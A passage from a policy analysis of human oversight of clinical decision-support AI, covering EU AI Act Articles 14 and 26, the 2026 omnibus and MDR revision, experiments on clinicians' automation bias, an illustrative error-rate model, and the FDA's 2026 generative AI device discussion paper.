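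The maker of Tool A could therefore keep one risk file. It might begin with the risk that the tool recommends a drug that interacts badly with another medicine. Under the MDR, the maker would first try to prevent the error, perhaps by having the tool check the patient's medication list. Under Article 14, the maker would then ask whether a psychiatrist could recognise a remaining error and reject the advice. The notified body could examine both steps in the same assessment.

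### What follows for Tool A

If Tool A uses a model trained on patient records and is in class IIa, it is high-risk, and both its maker and the hospital have oversight duties. The Act does not require specific features, but the following would be reasonable ways to comply.

| Ability under Article 14 | What the maker could build | What the hospital could do |
|---|---|---|
| Understand limits and monitor | A notice when the patient belongs to a group that was rare in the training data | Train psychiatrists on these groups and track unexpected recommendations |
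| Remain aware of automation bias | A prompt to record a provisional choice before the recommendation appears | Review a sample of accepted recommendations, as well as the rejected ones |
| Interpret the output | A display of the patient details that moved each drug up or down the ranking | Teach staff what the ranking measures |
| Disregard or override | A way to reject the advice without a second approval | Give every prescriber the authority to reject it |
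| Stop | A switch that turns off recommendations but leaves the patient record working | Name the people who may suspend the tool and keep another way to prescribe |

The hospital would have to do more than name an overseer. For instance, if several psychiatrists noticed that Tool A kept recommending full adult doses for frail older patients, the hospital would need a way to collect their reports, suspend the tool and inform the maker. It would also need the tool's logs to find out which patients the advice was for.

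Article 26 would place duties on a hospital that uses Tool A, whereas the US condition of independent review places no duty on the hospital or the clinician.

### What the 2026 omnibus changed

According to MedTech Europe (2026), the trade association for device makers, the Commission presented the AI omnibus on 19 November 2025. It did so partly because the technical standards and national authorities needed to apply the AI Act were late. Under the original timetable, the high-risk duties for devices would have started on 2 August 2027.

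The Parliament wanted more than a delay. Its amendments of 26 March would have moved medical devices and other products from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I, according to IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* (2026). The Act applies its high-risk duties directly to products under the laws in Section A, but largely leaves those duties to each product's own legislation in Section B. The Council wanted both the AI Act and medical-device law to keep applying to devices, and MedTech Europe reports that the Council's position prevailed.

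Negotiators reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance firm that follows the Act. The Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The European Union published the regulation, dated 8 July, on 24 July, and it came into force on 27 July. The regulation moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A, and it did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

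For AI that is high-risk because of its link to a medical device, the duties now start on 2 August 2028. For the uses listed in Annex III, they start on 2 December 2027. The position in December 2026 is therefore as follows:

| Duty | Who has it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design, usability and information under the MDR | Maker | Applies |
| Measures to support staff's knowledge of AI | Maker and hospital | Applies, but the omnibus weakened it |
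| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | Makers of generative AI | Applies, since 2 December 2026 for products already on sale before 2 August |
| Design for human oversight under Article 14 | Maker of high-risk AI | Starts on 2 August 2028 |
| Assigning and supporting overseers under Article 26 | Hospital or other deployer | Starts on 2 August 2028 |

The AI Act now comes closest to regulating clinicians' oversight of devices through its duty on staff knowledge, which it calls AI literacy. Makers and hospitals must take measures to develop their staff's knowledge, taking account of the staff's training and the patients concerned. Since the omnibus, they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A hospital could meet this duty by providing a suitable course, even if its psychiatrists still trusted Tool A too much afterwards.

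Products already on the market may be exempt from the oversight duties for longer. Under the amended Article 111, the high-risk rules apply to a system first sold before the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to a recital, one unit of the same type and model sold before that date is enough for the exemption. If Tool A's maker sold its first copy in July 2028, it could keep selling the same version to new hospitals without complying with Article 14, and those hospitals would not have duties under Article 26 either.

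This exception should matter less for software that changes often. Replacing the model that ranks the drugs would probably be a significant change, while correcting a spelling mistake would not. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It is unclear whether that deadline covers every public hospital.

To deal with overlap, the omnibus also requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, by 2 August 2027. These acts must specify where makers can follow product law instead of certain AI Act requirements. The Commission may limit a requirement only where the product law gives equivalent or higher protection, and the overall level of protection must not fall. The power covers Article 14 but not Article 26.

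The Commission would have difficulty using this power to set aside Article 14 for devices altogether. The MDR's risk-management rules overlap heavily with the AI Act's, so there is a strong case for treating them as equivalent. But the MDR has no express counterpart to Article 14's duties on automation bias and overriding an output. Unless the revised MDR adds one, a delegated act could more easily remove duplicate paperwork than the oversight requirement.

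### The proposal to move devices to Section B

The Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise the MDR is a separate bill, and the omnibus did not decide whether it will pass. Article 4 of the bill, reproduced in proposed amendments from the Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME, 2026), would move medical devices from Section A to Section B, a change the Parliament failed to get in the omnibus. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, expected the MDR revision to become the main forum for settling how the two laws fit together.

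Under Article 2(2) of the AI Act, only Article 6(1), a new article on real-world testing and the Act's closing provisions generally apply to high-risk systems covered by Section B. After the move, an AI device could still be classed as high-risk, but its maker would have no direct duty under Article 14 and the hospital would have none under Article 26. Read literally, Article 2(2) would also remove the AI literacy duty for these devices.

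If the bill became law before August 2028, the oversight duties would never take effect for medical devices. When the Parliament's health committee voted on the bill on 3 December 2026, the TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. The warning suggests the committee kept the move in some form.

The European Commission did not carry out an impact assessment of the bill. It said in the explanatory memorandum to its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) that one was neither necessary nor appropriate, partly because of the timing. It did publish an estimate of cost savings, at more than €3 billion a year for the whole package. The case for moving AI devices is therefore better supported on costs than on the effects on oversight.

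### Do the two laws duplicate each other?

Device makers argue that the MDR already requires them to control the risks of AI. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of AI software that helps pathologists detect cancer. The software's maker must already demonstrate clinical validity, manage safety throughout the product's life and monitor it after sale. The association argues that a separate procedure for the AI part would repeat this work without adding a useful safety check.

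The AI Act overlaps considerably with the MDR but does not create a wholly separate procedure. Under Article 43(3), the device's normal MDR assessment includes checking the AI requirements. The omnibus also lets existing notified bodies do this work if an authority has confirmed their competence, and gives them until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. Makers may still face extra documentation and delays, especially if few notified bodies qualify. These burdens are a good reason to combine the paperwork, but a weaker reason to remove requirements that the MDR doesn't contain.

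Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), which opposes the Parliament's omnibus amendments, argues that the move to Section B would leave AI devices with the high-risk label but without "meaningful high-risk obligations". The group also rejects "mirroring" the AI Act's requirements in the MDR as a solution. CPME would prefer more guidance and no changes to the current legal framework.

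Health Action International overstates the point if it means that AI devices would be lightly regulated, because makers would still need clinical evidence, risk management and, from class IIa upwards, a notified body. But the critics are right that the current MDR has no explicit rule on human oversight to replace Article 14. The MDR's duty to reduce use error addresses some of the same risks, since a confusing display can cause a psychiatrist to misread a recommendation. The duty fits automation bias less well, because a psychiatrist who reads a wrong recommendation correctly and follows it has used the software as its maker intended, so the maker could argue that no use error occurred.

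EU data protection law would fill little of the gap. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect a person, with exceptions that include explicit consent. It could apply to software that changes doses automatically. But with Tool A the psychiatrist makes the decision, and Article 22 doesn't set out what that psychiatrist must understand or be able to check.

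Much therefore depends on what would replace the AI Act's duties. The omnibus has two models for products in Section B. For machinery, the Commission must add requirements that reflect the AI Act's, including those on human oversight, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. For civil aviation, the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it adopts certain later rules. The machinery model would largely answer the criticism for makers, because a binding oversight rule would apply by the day the AI Act's own rule was due to start. Under the aviation model, devices could go for years without a binding oversight rule.

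Even the stronger model would probably place no oversight duties on hospitals. For machinery, the omnibus tells the Commission to carry over requirements for the product and its manufacturer, which do not include Article 26. If the MDR copied that model, Tool A's maker would have to give psychiatrists the means to understand and override the tool, but no EU rule on AI would require the hospital to choose competent overseers and give them the authority and support to act.

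## Do clinicians catch the errors of the software they supervise?

Clinicians catch some of the errors in software's advice, but they miss too many for professional review to be a reliable safeguard on its own. Several of the rules and proposals above depend on such review, including the US exemption for decision support and COCIR's plan to lower the class of supervised software. Most experiments have tested diagnosis, and only a few have tested the choice of treatment.

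### What happens when the advice is wrong

Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and her colleagues ran one of the best-known experiments, published in JAMA in December 2023. They asked 457 US hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases with chest X-rays. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. In some cases the clinicians saw predictions from an ordinary AI model, and in others from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw an explanation, an overlay marking the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

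According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. Ordinary predictions with explanations raised their accuracy by over four percentage points, while biased predictions without explanations lowered it by over 11. Adding explanations to the biased predictions helped little. Accuracy still fell by about nine points, even though the explanations included overlays that could have revealed the bias by highlighting areas that had little to do with the disease.

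A more recent trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether training solves the problem. Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with ordinary reference materials and optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to receive unaltered advice and, for the other half, planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases.

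Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in graded the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Participants given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Participants' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with planted errors.

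Those averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on these, the physicians given faulty advice chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the three flawed cases, against about 90% for the other group. The planted errors would then have lowered their accuracy by nearly 30 percentage points, even though they could ignore the advice and had recently learned how to question it. A hospital that meets the AI Act's literacy duty with a short course should probably not expect better results.

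The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so the results don't show whether partly faulty advice is worse than none. The advice also contained errors in half of all cases, far more often than a good product's would. This could have made the physicians more suspicious than they would be in a clinic, where a tool might be right twenty times in a row before making a mistake.

### Do explanations help clinicians check?

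Explanations matter legally because the FDA's condition of independent review relies on them. The evidence that they help clinicians is mixed, and much of it doesn't distinguish between clinicians checking the software better and trusting it more.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports a favourable result from a randomised experiment in which 101 physicians diagnosed radiology cases. A control group worked alone, while the others received advice from GPT-4 in the form of its standard output, a list of possible diagnoses, or a step-by-step account of its reasoning. The researchers did not correct the model's mistakes. Physicians who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the standard output.

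That is a large gain, but it is measured across all cases. If the advice was usually right, a persuasive explanation would raise average accuracy just by getting more physicians to follow it, and they might then follow wrong advice more often too. The list of diagnoses did 2.5 points worse than the standard output. With only 24 to 30 physicians in these groups, the difference may be due to chance, but it doesn't support the FDA's 2022 argument that people are less likely to over-trust a list than a single answer.

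Other researchers have found almost no benefit from showing clinicians what influenced the AI's prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI and 87.7% with its prediction. It was 88.5% when they also saw an image showing which areas had influenced the prediction, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

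### Evidence on treatment decisions

Treatment is harder to test than diagnosis because several choices may be acceptable. Researchers at Imperial College London therefore used recommendations that were plainly safe or unsafe in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024). Nineteen intensive care physicians each assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the physician examined a mannequin and the patient's data, then prescribed the next hour's fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The physician then saw an AI recommendation with an explanation and could change the prescription.

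Eye tracking showed that the physicians paid more attention to unsafe recommendations than to safe ones, so they seem to have noticed something odd. But they did not look at the explanations any more closely when the advice was unsafe. They probably judged the dose against their own idea of a sensible one. If so, a maker could supply everything the FDA recommends for independent review and clinicians might still not use it when the advice is unsafe. The experiment was small, and where someone looks is only a rough guide to what they are thinking. The unsafe doses were also fairly obvious, since doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the safety ratings. A subtler error, such as a dose slightly too high for someone with weak kidneys, would presumably be harder to notice.

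Physicians also change their decisions for the better when the advice is good. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 US physicians a video of a patient with chest pain and asked about triage, risk and treatment. The physicians answered once alone and again after seeing GPT-4's recommendations. Their accuracy rose from 47% to 65% when the patient in the video was a white man, and from 63% to 80% when the patient was a Black woman. The experiment did not test bad advice. But the same willingness to change a decision does harm when the software is wrong, and it may be difficult to train clinicians to resist bad advice without making them less receptive to good advice.

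The largest study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), covers 39,849 routine visits at 15 primary care clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. It compares clinicians with and without AI Consult, a language model tool that Penda worked on with OpenAI. The tool reads the record as the clinician fills it in and warns of possible mistakes, including in the treatment plan. The clinicians made all the decisions. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in how they said they felt afterwards.

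Clinicians using the tool still made about 87 treatment errors for every 100 made without it, a 13% reduction. The gain was modest but useful, and Penda got the full benefit only after actively encouraging its staff to use the tool. The researchers measured the combined result of clinicians and the tool, so the figures do not show how often a clinician rejected bad advice or abandoned a good plan because of it.

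AI Consult also reverses the order that most oversight rules are based on. The clinician makes a plan first and the software checks it for errors, whereas Tool A, the antidepressant adviser, makes a recommendation that the psychiatrist then checks. The Nairobi results are therefore good evidence that software can catch clinicians' errors, but weaker evidence that clinicians can catch errors made by software.

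### When does review reduce errors?

Whether review helps depends on how often the software is wrong and on two things the reviewer does. Suppose a tool makes an error in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *d* of those errors, but also wrongly overrules a share *f* of the correct outputs. Some final errors are mistakes by the tool that the reviewer missed, and the rest are mistakes that the reviewer introduced:

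final error = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose Tool A recommends an unsuitable drug for 100 of every 1,000 patients (*e* = 10%). Psychiatrists correct 40 of these errors (*d* = 40%) and leave 60, but they also replace 45 of the 900 suitable recommendations with unsuitable ones (*f* = 5%). The total is 105 errors, so review raises the error rate from 10% to 10.5%. If the tool were wrong for 200 patients, the same psychiatrists would leave 120 errors and introduce 40, so review would lower the error rate from 20% to 16%.

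The table keeps *d* at 40% and *f* at 5%. All the figures are invented for illustration.

| Tool's error rate | Error rate after review | Effect of review |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.1% | About three times as many errors |
| 5% | 7.8% | More errors |
| 10% | 10.5% | Slightly more errors |
| 20% | 16% | Fewer errors |
| 40% | 27% | Far fewer errors |

Review reduces errors only if the tool's error rate, *e*, is greater than *f*/(*d* + *f*), which in this example is about 11%. A reviewer who reduces errors when a tool is mediocre can therefore introduce more errors than they correct once the tool improves. The threshold depends on the reviewer's skill. If the psychiatrists corrected 60% of errors, roughly the rate implied by the flawed cases in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, review would help whenever the tool was wrong more than 7.7% of the time.

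The formula counts every error equally, but medical errors are seldom equally harmful. At an error rate of 10%, the psychiatrists remove 40 errors and add 45. Their review still does more good than harm if the errors they remove are on average 13% more harmful than the ones they add. A psychiatrist who reliably stops dangerous drug combinations, and otherwise sometimes swaps a good drug for a less good one, would easily exceed that threshold.

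In practice, *d* and *f* would also change with the tool. People who rarely see an error probably check less carefully, which would lower *d*, and overrule the software less often, which would lower *f*. A maker can't assume that figures measured on an early version will hold for a later one.

Patients can be better off with a tool than without it even when clinicians' review adds errors to its output. If psychiatrists working alone chose an unsuitable drug in 20% of cases, using Tool A and reviewing its suggestions would nearly halve that rate, to 10.5%.

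### When the software outperforms the reviewer

On some diagnostic tasks, AI is now much more accurate than the physicians who might supervise it. Microsoft published a study of its MAI-DxO system in *Science* on 22 October 2026, and also announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduced an earlier version of the test used in the study. The physician or AI starts with a short description of a patient and must ask questions and order tests to learn more.

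EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Physicians found it in 36% of cases with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

The comparison is limited because the physicians were generalists working alone, whereas a hospital would normally send such hard cases to specialists or a team. The cases were also simulations, and they covered diagnosis and the choice of tests, not treatment or patient outcomes. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will interact with the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'.

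An earlier study, published in Science in April 2026, used records of real emergency patients. According to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, objected to the claim that the model had beaten doctors at emergency room decisions. The task was to give a second opinion on the diagnosis, not to make real-time decisions or manage patients.

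Even with those limits, the results are a problem for oversight. If a tool is wrong in 17% of cases, as MAI-DxO was on the hard ones, a reviewer must correct its wrong answers at about five times the rate at which they change right answers to wrong ones, or they will lower its accuracy. Physicians who can solve only 36% of the cases themselves may find that difficult. However, checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, and a doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease might still see at once that a test result rules it out. Microsoft compared physicians with the system but did not have them review its answers, so its figures don't show how well they would do as reviewers.

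An older trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), gave half of its 50 physicians access to GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. Access did not significantly improve their scores, yet GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who had only the usual resources. The physicians with access evidently failed to get, or to accept, much of the help the model could have given them. Part of the gap may come from how the physicians prompted the model, since the researchers wrote the prompt when GPT-4 worked alone. Current models are far stronger than GPT-4, which makes wrongly overruling them more harmful.

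### Loss of skill

Routine use of AI might also make clinicians worse at the task they are supposed to supervise. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to help doctors find polyps during colonoscopy. They compared the adenoma detection rate in procedures performed without AI during the three months before its introduction and the three months after. This rate is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

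Among 1,443 patients, the rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or large. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and suggested that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause.

This was an observational study, so something else that changed at the centres could explain the drop. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that takes years to acquire. The doctors may have kept the skill but become less watchful because they were used to software pointing out polyps for them. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a later editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's findings "a reassuring signal". The question remains open for colonoscopy, and more so for prescribing, which relies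 less on spotting things quickly by eye.

If skill or attention does decline, reviewers will correct fewer of the software's errors, and a hospital that tested its doctors only when it bought the software would not notice. The decline would also weaken the power to stop a system, which Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to provide, because a department can safely switch off its software only if the staff can still do the work without it.

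### What else a reviewer contributes

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard, who both worked on the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, argue that accuracy is the wrong test of a clinician's role. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises their commentary in the Annals of Internal Medicine. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks, but write that "deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine". In their view, choosing a treatment means deciding which risks a particular patient should take, and guidelines and trials often don't fit patients with several illnesses or unusual goals.

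A psychiatrist might reject the antidepressant that a guideline ranks first because she knows the patient stopped taking a similar drug over weight gain, which the record does not mention. The rejection would be correct, but an experiment would count it as an error. Written cases contain everything the participants are supposed to know, so they leave out one of a clinician's main advantages, which is knowing things about the patient that are not in the record. Experiments that use them probably overstate how often reviewers are wrong to overrule software, so the formula should be used with care.

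Parsons and Rodman's other argument is about accountability. They think that someone who will have to answer for the result, and who expects to see the patient again, weighs the options differently from a system with nothing to lose. They add that this ownership is "real only when the clinician still reasons about the decision". Much of what could pass for oversight doesn't meet that condition. A doctor who approves a hundred recommendations an hour, or who never opens the portal, may be legally responsible without having reasoned about the decision. Accountability then mostly determines whom the patient can blame, which the law could also do by making the hospital or the manufacturer liable.

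Clinicians can also stop a fault that affects many patients, even if each clinician is poor at catching individual errors. Suppose Tool A recommends too high a dose for one group of patients, and each psychiatrist who sees such a case has a 10% chance of noticing. Most of these patients would get the wrong dose. But if the psychiatrists all judged independently, the chance that at least one had noticed after 50 cases would be 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or over 99%. The true figure would be lower, because colleagues who trust the same software tend to miss the same things.

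### Designing better checks

Makers and hospitals can improve oversight by, for example, sending reviewers only the cases where they are most likely to help. In the earlier illustration, the software made 100 errors among 1,000 patients. Suppose it can flag 200 cases as uncertain, and these contain 60 of the errors. If psychiatrists review only those 200, they leave 36 errors uncorrected and introduce seven. With the 40 errors in the unreviewed cases, the total is 83, compared with 100 without any review and 105 if psychiatrists review every case. But this works only if the software is good at identifying uncertain cases, and 800 patients would receive a treatment that no professional had considered.

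A gentler version leaves every case with the clinician but shows how much checking each one needs. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) randomised 72 AI-trained physicians in a trial of such a design, which tells users the model's average accuracy and adds a colour-coded confidence signal to each case. When the software assigns high confidence to a wrong answer, any signal of this kind could reassure the clinician enough to skip the check.

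The order of work can also matter. If the psychiatrist had to enter a provisional choice before seeing Tool A's recommendation, any disagreement would prompt a second look at a case where one of them is probably wrong. This takes longer, and a busy psychiatrist might enter a careless choice just to see the recommendation. The Nairobi tool avoids that problem because the clinician has to write a plan anyway.

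A maker can also test whether clinicians use the explanations it provides. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports such a test in ten cases, where the software's recommended insulin dose stayed the same but the reasons for it were randomly shuffled without the clinicians' knowledge. If clinicians accept a dose just as readily with nonsensical reasons as with real ones, they are not using the reasons to check it. A larger test that also planted errors in the doses would give a regulator direct estimates of *d* and *f* for a particular product and its intended users. The FDA suggests that some makers of exempt software may need to test whether users understand the material, but that is a lower standard than showing that users catch mistakes.

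## How might the FDA judge generative AI devices in future?

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, with 26 questions for the public. The paper describes a way to rank these devices by risk and a way to test them that resembles how doctors qualify. It also raises the possibility that the FDA could accept less certainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

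The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy change and sets no expectations for the evidence in future submissions. The agency also leaves open whether existing law allows these ideas or Congress would have to act. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) writes that the proposals for testing before sale appear to fit existing processes, but that the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers.

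Formal guidance could be years away. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA issued a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that key guidance followed years later. In the meantime, the FDA sets policy through decisions on individual products. The first predetermined change control plans, for example, appeared in 2020, before Congress had authorised them. Companies may therefore encounter the new paper's ideas in reviews of their own products long before the FDA formally adopts them.

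The FDA has traditionally tested software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. It is looking at new methods because the range of inputs and outputs for generative devices may be "too large for such testing to be practical", according to a passage quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

### The two-axis grid

The FDA would place each function of a device on a grid. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on the horizontal axis, which represents the software's activity:

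- **Non-directive information**, such as a risk score for a future cardiovascular event
- **Action-directing information**, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care
- **Supervised action**, in which the software does something itself, such as prescribing a drug, under a health care professional's supervision
- **Autonomous action**, in which it does so with no supervision

The vertical axis represents the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Risk rises along both axes, so software that only gives information can still rank high. More of the FDA's examples appear in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026):

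| Activity | Lower consequences | Higher consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain; how to adjust long-acting insulin |
| Acts autonomously | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

The FDA treats directiveness as a continuum. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an output becomes more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or action-oriented, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. For example, an app might tell a patient that people with her readings usually take four more units of insulin, and then advise her to talk to her doctor. She could take the extra insulin tonight,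 but her doctor may not see her for a month.

A chatbot might begin by explaining how insulin works and end by proposing a dose, so the FDA is considering judging such products over realistic conversations instead of by single replies. For software that decides whether someone needs urgent care, the agency would count both missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals as errors. Sending every patient to hospital causes needless treatment and anxiety, and patients may stop trusting the advice.

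Software for patients may rank higher than the same software for professionals because patients may be less able to tell whether an output is reliable. The FDA raises a similar concern about generalists using software in a specialist's field. It also suggests a higher rank for functions that measure something or process a signal, since even professionals often cannot check the result independently.

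### Where Tools A and B would go

The FDA has not published criteria for placing a function, so the positions below are estimates.

| Version | Activity | Consequence of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Tool A gives a psychiatrist a ranked list of antidepressants | Between non-directive and action-directing | Moderate for most patients |
| Tool A gives a psychiatrist one drug and dose | Action-directing | Moderate for most patients |
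| Tool A gives the same advice to a general practitioner | Action-directing | Somewhat higher, because the user is less able to check it |
| Tool B tells a patient how much insulin to inject | Action-directing | Severe |
| Tool B controls an insulin pump | Supervised or autonomous action | Severe |

The horizontal axis combines what the software does with who supervises it, and Tool B, the insulin calculator, shows why this is a weakness. If a patient uses Tool B alone, no professional sees the dose before or after the injection. If Tool B controls a pump and a clinic follows the readings, a professional might notice a run of bad doses. Yet the pump version ranks as riskier on this axis because the software delivers the insulin itself.

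The FDA could correct for this by moving the patient's version up the vertical axis, but the correction doesn't naturally belong there. Lenz compares the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risk, which considers the probability of harm and its severity. Harm is more likely when a patient can't recognise a wrong dose, but that doesn't make an overdose more severe. A company that has to justify each position separately would need to know where to count this factor.

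Supervised action ranks below autonomous action because supervisors are assumed to stop some errors. Experiments with clinicians suggest that the number they stop varies a great deal with the task and the tool, so a maker that claims the lower rank should have to measure how many errors supervisors stop when using its device.

### A matter of degree

Software either meets the independent-review condition in the Cures Act or fails it, whereas on the grid there would be degrees of supervision. The maker would need more evidence as the software became more independent or its errors more dangerous.

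Tool A, the antidepressant adviser, could be built on a language model in two versions. One would let the psychiatrist open the full studies behind a recommendation, and the other would show only summaries. The statute could exempt the first but not the second, even though they would sit close together on the grid and need similar evidence under it.

However, the grid applies only to software that is already a device, so the sharp legal boundary between devices and other software would remain. The law firm Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA considers its attention to users' clinical knowledge consistent with the independent-review criterion, but adds that the two frameworks do not match precisely. For instance, a tool that analyses a scan and gives a specialist a non-directive score could rank low on the grid but still not qualify for the exemption because it processes an image.

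Covington also notes that the FDA does not explain how much evidence it would require for devices in each region of the grid, or how the regions relate to classes I, II and III. Two devices at the same point on the grid might still face different requirements, as the Dexcom and UpDoc insulin apps did.

### Testing a device like a doctor

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to generative AI devices, similar to how doctors are licensed. A licensing exam can't cover every patient a doctor will meet, so it tests a range of skills, and the doctor then practises under supervision. For a device, benchmarking would replace the exam, and clinical confirmation would replace supervised practice.

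The test would cover the finished product, not just the foundation model (a general-purpose AI system that other companies adapt for their own products). Two companies could build on the same model and get quite different behaviour, because each adds its own instructions, medical sources, filters and screen design.

Benchmarking means running the device through large sets of standard tests without involving real care. Innolitics lists ten elements, from which the maker would use those that suit the device's purpose and risk:

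| Group | Element | What the tests might examine |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger | How soon the device sends a worsening patient for care, and whether it sends too many |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation, without refusing proper requests |
| Safety | Expressing uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge | Guidelines, drug interactions, patients with special needs |
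| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Useful follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Working with numbers | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function, unit conversions |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Clarity, empathy, coercive language, automation bias |
| Generalisability | Robustness | Repeated runs, rewording, long conversations |
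| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Dialects, literacy levels, demographic groups |
| Agentic skills | Planning and acting in several steps | Noticing failed tools, asking a person before irreversible actions |

For Tool A, a robustness test could describe the same depressed patient in twenty ways and check whether the recommended drug changes. A fixed formula would pass easily if someone entered the same data each time. Automation bias is harder to benchmark because the test must include psychiatrists to find out whether they follow the device's mistakes. A test without users can still show that the device's wording sounds too certain.

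The maker would set the methods and passing scores in advance. The graders, including any language model used as a grader, would have to be independent of both the maker and the model's developer. Lenz objects that passing scores should come from a device's design requirements, and that the FDA does not discuss how to write those requirements for a product whose outputs vary.

Existing benchmarks also have known weaknesses. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) describes MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions based on the US medical licensing exam, as a prominent example. A model may have seen such questions in training, and a test stops being useful once every product scores near the top. The FDA asks whether independent organisations could keep secret test sets, which would help keep the questions out of training data. According to the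 FDA's summary of a public meeting in November 2024, the agency's Aldo Badano described evaluation by human experts as clinically relevant but expensive and subjective.

### Confirmation in practice

A device that passes its benchmarks might still fail in a busy clinic, so the FDA would add clinical confirmation. It describes five methods, in order of increasing rigour. For Tool A, they might work like this:

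1. **Retrospective evaluation.** The maker runs the tool on the records of past patients.
2. **Shadow deployment.** The tool runs during real appointments, but its recommendations are hidden from the psychiatrist and don't affect care.
3. **Standardised patient interactions.** Trained actors play patients.
4. **Clinician adjudication.** Clinicians judge the tool's output on real cases.
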